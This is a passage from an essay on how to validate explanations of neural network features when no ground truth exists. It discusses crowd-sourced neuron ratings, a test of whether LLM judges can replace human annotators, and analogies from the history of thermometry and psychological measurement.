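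The experts did better than the automatic scores mainly on noisy features. They recognised 67% to 87% of these, while the automatic scores identified 10% and rated 58% as well explained. But the experts were not fully independent of the language models. One expert read the descriptions that the models agreed on before reading the texts, and later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring.

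### Rating more than the strongest activations

Crowd workers can help test an explanation without judging it. Studies usually show them the images that most activate a neuron and ask whether a description fits. The answers can't reveal that the description is wrong about weaker activations, or that many images fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) instead measures the correlation between the description and the neuron's activations over all images. Raters only have to say whether, for example, a picture contains a lizard.

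Labelling every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600, according to an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). The researchers reduce the cost in two ways. First, they use a cheap image model to predict which images fit the description, and mostly sample images where both this prediction and the activation are far from average. They weight the sampled images to correct for the uneven selection. Second, they use Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote to combine the raters' answers, with a measured error rate of 13%.

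Suppose 1% of images contain a lizard, and two of three raters say that a particular image does. A majority vote would accept this, but the probability of a lizard is only

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2 \times 0.13}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 \times 0.13 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2 \times 0.87} \approx 0.06.$$

If all three see a lizard, it is 0.75. In the final version, the sampling cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the new way of combining answers cut the ratings per image about threefold. Together, they made the evaluation roughly 40 times cheaper.

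This is a sensible use of annotators, since they know much more about lizards than about neurons. But the formula still depends on human judgement, because Oikarinen and colleagues measured the 13% error rate by comparing raters' answers with ImageNet's labels, which also came from people and contain mistakes. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the formula can't correct a mistake that all the raters share, such as calling a newt a lizard.

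### When a model may replace annotators

It is hard to say in the abstract how much agreement with people is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed asking whether a language model agrees with a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three people label a sample of items, typically 50 to 100.
2. The researchers leave out one person and compare how well she and the model match the others on each item.
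3. They calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as she does, and $\rho^h$, the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance of 0.1 to 0.2 for the model's lower cost.
5. They repeat this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

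On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. The result could depend on the exact question. For example, on photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to datasets where different people label different items. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. One collection of small photographs also had original labels to compare the results with. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

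Passing the test justifies replacing those annotators but doesn't show that they were right. Calderon and colleagues proved that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score. If three annotators all miss a coded slur and the model recognises it, the model scores lower than they do on that item. Omar and colleagues accept that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

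The choice of annotators also matters, especially since some LLM judges agree more with crowd workers than with experts. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. Only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Thermometers without a true thermometer

Physicists once had a similar problem. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, and checking this seems to require a thermometer already known to be accurate. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists started from sensations of hot and cold, accepted instruments that broadly agreed with them, and then used the instruments to correct the sensations. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice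 water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them to different densities. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature.

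Human labels could have the same role as those first sensations. The name "insults" is a reasonable start because the feature is active on comments that people recognise as insults. Activation tests then show that the name is wrong for "I am a gay man", so researchers change it. Interventions may lead them to change it again. Researchers can make these corrections using several imperfect standards, as long as the standards fail in different ways.

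Psychologists do something similar with qualities such as anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that when no single outcome can serve as the standard, psychologists should validate a test by checking how its scores relate to other things. They might expect scores on an anxiety test to rise before an exam and to have little to do with vocabulary. Likewise, a feature for insults should be active on insults in new slang and less active when the context shows that friends are joking. Its activity should also make a flag more likely. If one of these predictions fails, the feature's name, the theory of insults or the experiment may be wrong.

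Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly want claims about models to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of their examples shows how mutual correction can fail. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would not. If researchers use only similar data, several tests could agree without showing which one the neuron represents. To find out, they need to test sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

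Errors that all the instruments share are harder to find. Mercury and air thermometers are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, but the language models that write, score and judge explanations were trained on much of the same text. Suppose three scorers are each wrong about 10% of features. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on only 0.1%. If half of each scorer's errors come from a shared bias, all three are wrong together on at least 5%, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues note that models may agree on a description because of shared biases, so DECODE adds three automatic scores as a further check. But two of those scores come from a language model that also wrote some of the descriptions.

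Regnault's method had this limit too, because agreement among air thermometers couldn't show that air expands evenly. Physicists later made progress on that question with thermodynamics, which defines temperature without relying on any particular substance. Nobody has a comparable theory of what it takes for a model to represent an insult.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Another way to answer the regress is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should evaluate work on explaining models by whether it leads to useful decisions that people would not otherwise have made, such as removing harmful training examples or overriding a diagnosis. They want researchers to compare the results with those of simpler methods, such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also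 want researchers to test whether users make better decisions, because explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

For example, given the explanation "words common in abusive comments", the news site might add harmless comments by gay users to the training data. The team could count wrongly blocked comments before and after, and compare the change with the effect of adding the same number of random comments. A larger improvement would show that the explanation was useful, whether or not anyone had found it convincing.

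Someone still has to decide which comments the model blocked wrongly. A hospital can check many of its decisions against biopsies, but the news site has to ask more people. If those people object to the same harmless words as the original annotators, the count of wrongly blocked comments will be too low.

Usefulness is also not a reliable sign that an explanation is true. A correct explanation may change no decision, perhaps because the team was going to retrain the model anyway. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research can be valuable before anyone has a use for it. And a false explanation can lead to a decision that looks good at first. If the team wrongly named the feature "gay identity", it might switch the feature off, and the model would block fewer harmless comments by gay users. The team might discover its mistake only when the model started letting insults through.
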